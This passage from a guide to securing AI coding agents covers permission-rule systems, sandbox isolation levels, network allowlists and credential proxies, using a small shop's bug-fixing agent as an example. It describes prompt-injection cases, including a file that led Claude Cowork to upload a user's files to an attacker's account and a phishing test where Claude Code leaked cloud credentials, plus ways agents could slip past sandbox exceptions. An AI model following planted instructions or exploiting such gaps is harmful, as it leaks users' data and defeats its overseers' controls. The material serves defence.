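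A skill that passes a scan may also do things that a company wouldn't permit. Of 29,257 skills that every scanner rated clean, OATS flagged 705 for instructing agents to do things that many companies forbid, usually downloading code and running it immediately. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. Of 100 flagged skills checked by hand, 92 were correctly flagged. Most were ordinary installers, which a small start-up might accept but a bank might not. When Taneja and Weber ran an agent on 53 skills of this kind, it attempted a forbidden action with 23 of them, and OATS blocked every attempt.

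### Rules about data and where it came from

If several tools can reach the same data, each tool needs its own rule. A shop that limits its database tool to the orders table needs another rule for the admin website that displays the same orders. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data rather than to the tools. Each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, such as years, months and days for a calendar. A permission combines one part of the hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026.

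When the agent makes a call, a function written for that application uses the arguments to work out which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the agent's existing permissions cover everything it needs. In a flight-booking demonstration, AC4A let an agent with permission to read June check that month's calendar, but stopped it from reading July or adding an event on 29 June. The same permissions worked when the agent used a browser, where AC4A hid the parts of the page the agent wasn't allowed to see.

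Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A only on this task and a game of noughts and crosses. They didn't measure how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate calls it refuses. AC4A also depends on each application's function correctly reporting what a call needs. If the calendar's function reports that a call needs only January when the call also reads part of February, AC4A will allow it. Permission for one level covers everything beneath it, including things the application adds later, so new features can become available to the agent without a review. AC4A can't yet easily express a condition such as "purchases under $200".

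Whether a call is safe can also depend on what the agent read before making it. Ji, Wu and colleagues built SEAgent to track this in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). It uses mandatory access control, in which every program must follow a central policy it can't change. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information passes between tools, agents and databases during a task. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what kind of action it takes, how sensitive its effects are, and whether its output is private or untrusted.

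One of SEAgent's rules blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity. Under this rule, the shop's agent couldn't propose a fix after reading a customer's bug report unless the developers labelled proposing a change as low-sensitivity. They could justify that label because a developer has to accept each change, but the protection depends on how well developers choose such labels.

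SEAgent reduced the success rate of planted instructions on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. It also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. For both benchmarks, a language model drafted the labels and people checked them. SEAgent wrongly blocked 5.13% of legitimate tasks that used three or more tools, and none that used one or two.

That 5.13% was only two tasks, in which the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these refusals. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's instructions through. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so it protects only against the paths that its rules forbid.

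### Rules that change with the task

Progent's rules set conditions on a tool's arguments, such as a maximum number, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Progent checks forbid rules first, then allow rules, and blocks any call that no rule covers. It differs from the other systems mainly in that a language model writes the rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model then proposes changes to the rules as the agent learns more.

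A planted instruction could persuade the model to loosen the rules. To prevent this from happening unnoticed, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions mechanically, compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

This means that *P′* allows nothing that *P* didn't already allow. Any other change needs approval.

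In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs more tools for this, and a person has to approve them. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent automatically limits its messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver flags the change and a person can refuse it.

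With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, though Shi and colleagues don't report a separate rate of false refusals. The absolute reduction is smaller for models that resist these attacks better, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

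These tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the rules. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results may cause it to relax them. The solver catches every relaxation but can't distinguish a necessary one from a malicious one, so a person still has to judge. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, a bug report might lead the shop's agent to add a security flaw to its fix and push the fix to a permitted branch.

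### Who writes the rules

An agent may be subject to rules from a company's administrators, the developer using it, the project it is working on and whoever built the agent. In Claude Code, users can't override the administrators' rules, and a deny rule from any of these sources beats an allow rule from any other. However, on a computer with no company-managed settings or login, a type of extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

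Rules that come with someone else's code need particular care, because a project might include an allow rule that lets the agent run the project's own malicious scripts. Claude Code normally ignores a project's allow rules until the user has marked the folder as trusted. It applies the deny and ask rules straight away, because they can only restrict the agent. Docker, whose software packages and runs programs, lets a user's safety settings override those of the agent's author. If the user hasn't chosen any, the author's settings apply, and these may let every call run without a prompt.

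Users also create rules while they work. When Codex asks for approval, it may suggest a rule covering similar future commands. OpenAI advises users to check these suggestions carefully, since a rule accepted in a hurry can be as broad as the one for Python.

Generating rules from each request saves work, but requests are often ambiguous. "Fix the bug in report 214" doesn't specify which files the agent may edit or whether it needs order data. A model writing the rules has to either guess or wait until it has read the report, which a stranger may have written. AC4A has a mode in which a model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond keeping a log.

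The shop's developers should therefore write the five rules by hand. They could use a model to narrow the rules for each task, as long as it can't remove the deny rules. Progent supports this by checking a fixed set of rules first, so no rule the model generates can permit a call that the fixed rules forbid.

The rules also need protection from the agent. OATS runs on the same computer as the agent it checks, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with a shell could edit the settings that turn OATS on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default sandbox lets the agent write to the project, except for the Codex settings folder, which is read-only. The shop's rule against editing the agent's rules covers only the file-editing tool, so a script the agent runs could still change them unless the operating system prevents it.

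## Building a sandbox for an agent that writes code

The shop's agent can edit the tests, so permission to run them lets it run any code. On a developer's laptop, that code and every program it starts have all of the developer's permissions. The code could read the developer's private keys, for example. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that a coding agent can do everything its user can unless something restricts it.

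Better rules wouldn't fix this. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, points out that a check before execution can only block a command or allow it, and that agents have to run code they have written to be much use. A sandbox works while the code is running, with the operating system refusing any forbidden action, whichever program attempts it and however the agent wrote the command.

### What a sandbox limits

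To open a file, start another program or send data, a program has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel (the core of the operating system). A sandbox restricts which requests the kernel will grant to a process (a running program) and to any processes it starts.

Linux has several features for sandboxing, and most sandboxes combine them. Namespaces give a process its own view of parts of the system, including the running processes, the network, the mounted file systems and the user accounts (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). Bubblewrap is a small tool that builds sandboxes from namespaces. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Codex uses bubblewrap to make the whole file system read-only for a command, then make chosen folders writable and cut off the network.

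With Landlock, the kernel lets a process open only the files on a list, though the process's view of the file system stays the same. Seccomp filters system calls. It can block calls that ordinary software rarely needs, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to reach a kernel bug. On a Mac, Seatbelt applies a profile of allow and deny rules to a process.

Sandboxes should also limit memory, processor use and time, because generated code can contain infinite loops and resource leaks, as *AgentBay* (2025) notes. A bad fix to the discount code might keep recalculating a price until the laptop runs out of memory. With a cap, the test fails and the laptop keeps working. Linux control groups enforce such caps in the kernel. Codex's shell tool lets the model set a time limit, so the harness needs to enforce a maximum.

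A limit is only dependable if the operating system enforces it. Wiesen's first sandbox for Codex on Windows restricted file writes well. It created a separate identity for the sandbox, and Windows allowed a write only if both the user and that identity had permission. But a proper network block needed administrator rights, which Wiesen wanted to avoid asking for, so this version changed the settings that network tools normally read to point them to a dead address. Any program could ignore those settings and connect directly. The current version asks for administrator rights during setup and runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, whose outgoing traffic the firewall blocks.

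### Levels of isolation

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox built from Landlock and seccomp and compares it with other kinds of sandbox. The start-up times below come from this paper, except the one for the full virtual machine. The paper benchmarks only Sandlock and Docker, so the other times are rougher.

| Level | How it works | What an attacker must get past | Start-up | Upkeep |
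|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp) | The host's kernel applies rules to a process | The rules, or the host's kernel | About 6–30 ms | A list of permitted paths |
| Container | The process has its own files and tools but uses the host's kernel | The container's settings, or the host's kernel | About 300 ms with Docker | An image (a packaged set of files and programs) to build and update |
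| gVisor | An ordinary program stands in for the kernel and handles most system calls | gVisor, then the host | About 200 ms | An image, and some slow or incompatible build tools |
| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | The guest's kernel, then the software that runs the virtual machine | About 100 ms | An image, a kernel and a host that supports virtualisation |
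| Full virtual machine | A complete guest operating system | The same, though usually with more virtual devices to attack | Longest, because a whole system boots | A second operating system |

Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). In a virtual machine, an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still doesn't control the host. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) argues that microVMs are therefore stronger than containers, and notes that Amazon runs its cloud customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. Prasakis leaves open how Seatbelt compares with a microVM. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces Seatbelt's rules, so the answer depends on which attacks one expects.

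A badly configured virtual machine can be less protective than a well-configured process sandbox. If the developer gives the virtual machine write access to their whole home folder, the agent can delete that folder without exploiting a kernel vulnerability.

Start-up time matters most when the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. Wang and Zheng say that an agent may run untrusted code dozens of times a minute. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would spend nine seconds of each minute starting up, bubblewrap about one second and Sandlock about a fifth of a second. If the harness creates one sandbox for a whole task, even Docker's start-up time hardly matters. *Tracekit Box* gives each job its own Firecracker machine for this reason, although it puts the boot time higher, in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

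The lighter tools also have limits. Sandlock needs no administrator rights, and it can cut off the network when a script finishes installing packages and starts running tests. It passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which covered forbidden files, forbidden network destinations and excessive memory use. But these were simple tests of whether the rules worked, and nobody tried to break out. Sandlock also counts memory requests itself instead of using control groups, which Wang and Zheng acknowledge are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. They recommend microVMs for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

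### Choosing a level

The choice of sandbox depends on who could have influenced the code, what the host holds and whether anyone is watching. A process sandbox is reasonable when a developer is present and the agent is working on the developer's own code. If strangers could have influenced the code, and the host holds anything the company can't risk losing or leaking, the agent should have a virtual machine. A container is a fair compromise when the host is expendable or a virtual machine isn't practical. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), for example, describes a system that uses containers only for work on graphics processors, which are hard to share with a virtual machine.

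When an agent runs unattended, the sandbox also has to cover the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools, connections to outside tools and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone for unattended work. Developers can instead run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, or wrap it in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire program.

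The bug-fixing agent reads strangers' bug reports, installs other people's packages and may work overnight, so it should run in a virtual machine on a host with nothing else of value. A process sandbox could be enough for a developer who uses the same agent during the day for a small change.

People also have to be willing to use the sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, and fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The obstacles included setting up the environment and sharing files with it. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and Prasakis treats the result as an informal signal. If it is even roughly right, a process sandbox will often protect developers better in practice than a virtual machine, because they are more likely to leave the process sandbox on than to set up the virtual machine.

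### Three systems at Anthropic

Anthropic has built sandboxes at three of these levels. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last for one session. Because the code doesn't run on the user's computer, the main concern is protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and keeping customers' work separate. Anthropic focused its reviews on the parts it had built around gVisor, reasoning that gVisor and seccomp had withstood capable attackers for years. Across Anthropic's products, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable, and the part that failed was a network proxy Anthropic wrote itself.

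Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer and needs the developer's files and tools. At first it asked for approval before every write, shell command or network connection, but within weeks users were paying less attention to the prompts. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can read files and write inside the project, but have no network access by default. Within those limits, the agent can work mostly without interruption.

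Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Someone who used to see 100 prompts would now see about 16, which should leave more attention for each one. But the figure doesn't measure safety, since a sandbox that allowed access to every file and website would reduce prompts at least as much. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions the sandbox blocked, or whether people judged the remaining prompts any better. The figure also comes from one company's staff, whose work may suit the sandbox better than other people's.

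Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's computer. Many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic didn't want Cowork's safety to depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Users can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions.

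Even a single shared folder can expose files outside it if it contains a symbolic link, a file that redirects programs to another location. Software that checks the link's path before following it may approve a file outside the folder, so Cowork follows links first and then checks where they lead.

Anthropic originally ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command, but no program outside Cowork's virtual machine could grant exceptions. However, Cowork didn't work at all if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop onto the host and left code execution inside. Claude can now help the user fix a failed start.

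Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, which seems right for the code, since it still runs inside the virtual machine. But Anthropic also moved local tool servers (programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools) onto the host, where the virtual machine no longer contains them. It treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to permit.

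### What coding agents do by default

Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, while Claude Code's is off until someone enables it. *Harness Engineering* found that sandboxes took thousands of lines of code to build and that some large agents had none. The developers of Pi, one of the agents in the study, left a sandbox out because they thought a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

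The table gives the defaults when the sandbox is on. The defaults for the agent built into the code editor Zed come from Zed's *Sandboxing*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer | Most of the file system |
| Commands can write to | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | The project and a temporary folder |
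| Network | Closed until someone or something approves a host | Closed | Closed until the user approves access |
| Git's records inside the project | Hooks and configuration are read-only | All read-only | All read-only |
| If bubblewrap is missing on Linux | Runs commands without a sandbox | Uses a bundled substitute and shows a warning | May run the command without a sandbox and show a warning |

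All three let commands read far more than they can change. This helps tools work without much setup, but a command can usually read passwords and keys elsewhere on the computer, so the closed network is the main thing preventing a leak.

The products differ more in how they protect Git, the software that records changes to code. Git can run scripts called hooks when someone commits (saves a set of changes) or merges. If an agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit might run the agent's code outside the sandbox. Codex and Zed prevent this by making all of Git's records read-only, which also stops the agent from committing inside the sandbox. Claude Code protects the hooks and configuration but still lets the agent commit. This is convenient for the shop, because its agent has to commit a fix before it can propose one.

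### A configuration for the bug-fixing agent

The shop can start with a virtual machine like this:

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One bug, then deleted | Planted files and instructions don't carry over to the next task |
| Repository | Read-only copy, which the agent clones inside the machine | A bad command can ruin only the clone |
| Other host folders | None | The agent has no use for them |
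| Agent's account | An ordinary user, not an administrator | The agent can't change the system's settings |
| Memory | 4 GB | A runaway test can't freeze the host |
| Processes | 200 | A program can't keep starting copies of itself |
| Time | 10 minutes per command, two hours per bug | Infinite loops end |

The read-only repository comes from *Steerability via constraints*, whose earlier design gave the sandbox a writable copy and checked what came back. In the newer design, the agent cannot write to the original, and a person decides which branches to fetch. The last three values are starting points for a small shop. If the tests normally need 1.5 GB and three minutes, these limits leave ample room, and the developers can raise them if legitimate tests fail.

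Inside the machine, a process sandbox adds narrower limits on shell commands. For Claude Code, the developers could put these settings in its managed settings file, which administrators control:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/shop"],
      "denyWrite": ["~/shop/deploy"]
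    }
  }
}
```

The first three settings turn the sandbox on, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and stop the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. The file settings hide the agent's home folder except for the clone; Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives a similar example. The agent starts in the clone, so it can write there, but not to the deployment settings.

The earlier rule against editing deployment settings applies only to the file-editing tool, so the last setting also stops scripts the agent runs from editing them. The developers need both because the sandbox's settings don't apply to Claude Code's file tools. Claude Code already prevents sandboxed commands from changing its own settings files, so the agent can't use a script to loosen its rules.

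This configuration will cause some failures. If a developer changes the deployment settings on the main branch, the agent can't merge that change, because Git can't replace a file the sandbox protects. The simplest fix is to start again with a fresh clone. Tests that need a database must start their own, since a sandboxed command on Linux can't connect directly to a database running outside the sandbox. Programs installed in the home folder need an entry under "allowRead".

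Codex users can write a similar policy as a permission profile, a feature still in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends extending the built-in workspace profile instead of starting from scratch, because this keeps the built-in protections. One rule can then hide every file whose name ends in ".env", where developers often keep passwords.

### Setup errors and how to notice them

The most obvious error is sharing too much. A developer might share the whole home folder because a tool needs one file from it. If the sandbox is a container, the developer may also share Docker's control socket, a channel for sending Docker commands, so that the agent can start other containers. Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the agent access to the host. Developers can find such errors by checking the list of shared folders and sockets, where every entry should have a reason. No failure in normal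 use will alert them, since extra access only makes tasks easier.

Exceptions can also let an agent bypass the sandbox. Claude Code lets users exclude commands from the sandbox, and an excluded command runs with the user's full access. If a user excludes a script that the agent can edit, the agent can change the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

Permission rules can have a similar effect. With Claude Code's default settings, a rule that allows a command also lets the agent retry it outside the sandbox without a prompt. The shop's rule allowing the tests would therefore let the agent run its own code outside the sandbox after a failure. Setting "allowUnsandboxedCommands" to false, as in the configuration above, prevents this.

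Some settings come from the project itself and may take effect before the user has agreed to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed project material too early. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file containing a hook in a repository. When a developer opened the repository to review a change, the hook ran before the trust prompt appeared. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration. Anyone building a harness can check for this problem by opening a test project with a harmless hook, declining to trust the project, and confirming that the hook didn't run.

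A sandbox may also fail to start without anyone noticing. On Linux this can happen because bubblewrap isn't installed, or because the system's security policy stops bubblewrap from creating namespaces, as Ubuntu's does by default in some recent versions. The agent still works, and may work better, because nothing blocks it. Several days without a blocked action are therefore a reason to check that the sandbox is running.

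It is easy to make a mistake when checking that the sandbox works. Anthropic suggests having Claude try to create a file in the home folder, which should fail. The developer has to ask Claude to do this, because commands the developer types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command for running a program in its sandbox to see what happens.

A sandbox can also run with the wrong settings. If Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime can't find a settings file in the usual place, it starts anyway with strict defaults, which a developer can notice because ordinary work fails. The problem is harder to notice in Codex. If an older sandbox setting remains in any configuration file it loads, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the permission profile, so it is worth testing whether Codex blocks access to a file that only the new profile forbids.

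On Linux, some protections cover only files that exist when the sandbox starts. Anthropic's runtime scans for sensitive files at launch and doesn't protect ones created later, such as the hooks in a newly cloned repository. Zed warns of a similar gap. Anthropic advises reviewing any files an unattended session created, since the developer's own tools may later run them outside the sandbox. An editor, for instance, may run a project's code as soon as it opens the folder.

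Even a correct sandbox can make it harder for security teams to watch for attacks. Companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection software, which monitors computers for suspicious activity, couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that contains Claude also keeps that software out, so the software detects only one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A process sandbox has less of this problem because the commands inside it remain ordinary processes on the host.

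The shop also deletes the virtual machine after each bug, which would erase any evidence of an attack. Its developers should have the machine send records of commands and file changes to a separate computer while the agent works, and make sure the agent can't alter the records already there.

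## Limiting network access and credentials

The shop's virtual machine limits which files its agent can reach, but the agent also needs network access to download packages, push its fixes and connect to the model. Each of these connections can carry data out of the sandbox. Engineers call this outgoing traffic egress.

A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access, because neither limit is enough alone. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to other computers. If the network is closed but file access is unrestricted, the agent can edit a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, such as a terminal's startup script, and that program can make the connection instead.

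### What each network setting costs

The safest setting is no network access at all, but then the agent can't install packages. Codex's cloud version therefore uses two phases. First, a setup script downloads the packages with full internet access and any secrets it needs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. If the agent later needs another package, it can't download it while offline. Because the setup phase has no network limits, a malicious package could also steal the secrets while it installs.

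Open internet access lets the agent install anything, but an attacker's instructions can then make it send data anywhere. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a case similar to the shop's, in which a bug report includes a script that supposedly reproduces the bug. When the agent runs it, the script sends part of the project's history to a stranger's server.

The usual compromise is an allowlist enforced by a proxy, a program that relays requests to other servers. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, commands can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each destination against the list. Tools that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, fail even when their destination is on the list. Someone also has to maintain the list, and OpenAI says finding the right domains may take trial and error.

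The proxy normally checks only the destination name that the program supplies, because the rest of the connection is encrypted. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic gives stronger protection, but every program in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate.

On a developer's own computer, Codex blocks commands from accessing the network by default, but developers can easily allow more access than they intend. Network access and the filtering proxy have separate settings, and if a developer turns on network access without the proxy, commands can connect to anything. With both on, the allowlist starts empty, and a rule that denies a domain overrides one that allows it. Codex can still search the web while its commands are offline, because by default it uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains.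 Using the index reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's network policy for its own staff's use of Codex. The policy allows outbound access to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The published example allows Microsoft's login service and all of OpenAI's subdomains, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. OpenAI doesn't report how often the policy blocks a request or requires approval.

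The shop's agent may work overnight, so its proxy should block unfamiliar domains instead of asking for approval. The agent needs to reach only the shop's own store of approved packages, the service that hosts the repository, and the model provider. OpenAI's preset list for downloading packages has about 70 domains, including google.com and azure.com. The shop's list is safer, but somebody has to run the package store and keep it secure. A package service was involved in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

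Blocked requests can help developers correct the list of allowed addresses. When the firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. A developer reviewing the pull request can then decide whether the agent needed a missing package or had no reason to contact that address.

### Why an allowed domain grants every function on it

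Even a short allowlist can let data out. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, so its proxy allowed that domain. Someone outside the company reported an attack that used this access. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a domain on the list.

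Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function available there. In this case, allowing access to the model also allowed file uploads to anyone's account.

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program.

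This fix ties requests to the right account at only one service, so other services need their own checks. If the shop allowed all of github.com, the agent could follow an instruction in a bug report to push the source code to a stranger's repository, using a credential included in the report. OpenAI's policy of allowing all its own subdomains could have the same weakness unless something else checks whose account a request uses.

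Simpler restrictions can narrow an entry. GitHub lets administrators allow only addresses under a particular path, such as one project's folder on a package server. OpenAI lets users restrict requests to three methods meant for fetching information, which blocks ordinary uploads. But a program can put data in the address it requests, so the method restriction doesn't stop leaks to a server that an attacker controls. The method restriction wouldn't have suited Cowork, because a program has to send data to the API to use the model.

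### When the user passes on the attacker's instructions

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the harmful instruction came from the agent's own user, and Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This is good evidence that the model would not have prevented this attack. But all the runs used the same prompt, so the 96% rate isn't an estimate of how often deception works in general.

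The model's defences had nothing unusual to detect because the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same steps would have followed them too.

Blocking access to the credential files or blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the attack. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read credential files unless someone lists them as protected. The sandbox's network rule can also fail, because in the ordinary interactive mode Claude Code asks the user whether to allow a new destination, and this user had already been deceived. A strict setting makes the proxy refuse the connection without asking.

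The shop should use both limits. If the attacker had collected the credentials through an approved domain, as in the Cowork case, only the file boundary would have helped.

During the investigation, Anthropic staff discussed the working prompt on Slack. Someone pointed out that this created a further risk, because some of the company's agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that the company would notice if an agent picked up the text.

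### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox, but it can still use that credential through a proxy, as Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends. The agent sends a request without the credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar design, in which programs in the sandbox have only a placeholder and the proxy replaces it with the real credential. If the request is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt it to add the credential. Developers can avoid this decryption by giving the agent a tool that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox.

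Claude Code's web version uses a proxy for Git. Git authenticates to the proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks this credential and the branch the agent is pushing to, then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub. A proxy like this would suit the shop, because its rule against pushing to the main branch covers only the push tool. The proxy would also stop a script that tried to push there without the tool.

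Credentials can get into the sandbox by accident, inside files. Anthropic lists common places to check, including ".env" files, settings for package managers and saved Git passwords. Making these files read-only doesn't help, since reading a password is enough to steal it. The shop should also search the repository's history, because deleted passwords are probably still there.

Claude Code can hide the secret part of a file from sandboxed commands and leave the rest readable. By default, if the pattern meant to find the secret matches nothing, those commands can read the whole file, including the secret. A developer can check the pattern by asking Claude to print the file from a sandboxed command, or use a stricter setting that blocks the file when the pattern matches nothing.

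A proxy prevents the agent from copying a credential, but the agent can still misuse it. If the proxy adds an administrator's key to every request, the agent has an administrator's powers for as long as it runs. The credential itself therefore needs narrow permissions.

### Credentials for one task

Many agents use keys that last for months and work for anyone who has them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that work for only one service. It also recommends requiring the sender to prove that it holds a separate private key, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. The shop can issue a token for each bug and have it expire after two hours, when the virtual machine's time runs out. The expiry protects against someone finding the token in a log the next day, but not against an attack that uses the token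 immediately, so the permissions matter as much as the lifetime.

Ordinary tokens can't always express what a task needs. With OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to an account, a token can carry permission to transfer money but, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, can't specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can include such details, and NIST presents it as a response to permissions that are too broad. *Beyond OAuth* objects that each call would still need its own permission, which in practice means confirming every step. The shop can mostly avoid this problem because the Git proxy checks the branch, even if the token can't limit access by branch.

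Databases have their own permissions. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access much more widely than one that can change live data. For bugs that involve orders, the shop can create a database role that can read two tables in the copy with invented customers and do nothing else. The agent gets no access to the real customer database. Because the database enforces the role, its limits still apply if the harness has a faulty rule or the database tool has a bug.

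The agent should also have its own identity. NIST warns that when people lend their credentials to agents, nobody can tell afterwards who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and permissions, linked to the person or system operating it. The shop's records would then show that the bug-fixing agent pushed a change while working for a particular developer. If the agent used the developer's account, the developer would appear to have pushed it.

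It is still unsettled how far an agent's permissions should depend on its user's. Anthropic is considering whether an agent should have its own permissions or inherit its user's, and suspects the answer may be a blend of the two. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has a project on the subject, but according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it is still collecting comments and deciding the project's scope.

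Giving an agent its own identity allows its access to be revoked without locking out its user. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine gets a limited session token that can be revoked separately. Revocation is more complicated when several people or agents share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

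For the bug-fixing agent, the arrangement could look like this:

| Service | How the agent reaches it | Credential | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package store | The network proxy | None | Downloading approved versions |
| Repository | The Git proxy | A token for this bug, held by the proxy | Reading one repository and pushing to branches that begin with "agent/" |
| Invented customers | A database tool outside the virtual machine | A read-only role, active for this task | Reading two tables |
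| Model provider | The network proxy | The shop's key, added by the proxy | Requests to the model, but no file uploads |

The proxy should replace or reject any key the agent supplies for the model provider, which blocks the method the attacker used in Cowork. If a developer notices something strange during the night, they can revoke the repository token, disable the database role and stop the virtual machine. These steps prevent further requests but can't retrieve data that has already left.

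### Remote tool servers

An agent also sends data out when it calls a tool on someone else's server, since the server receives every argument in the call. Network limits may not cover these calls. For example, GitHub's firewall for Copilot doesn't apply to MCP tool servers.

According to Anthropic, anything external that an agent uses may contain malicious code, and the text it returns may contain malicious instructions. Developers can reduce the risk of malicious code by reading the code of a tool they install and keeping it at a fixed version. This does little about malicious instructions, because even a GitHub tool that developers have checked can return a file in which somebody else has written them. With a remote server, developers also lose much of the protection against malicious code, because the operator can change the code at any time after they approve it.

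In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the official public registry of MCP servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed silently at least once, meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were probably harmless rewording, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the software connecting to the server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

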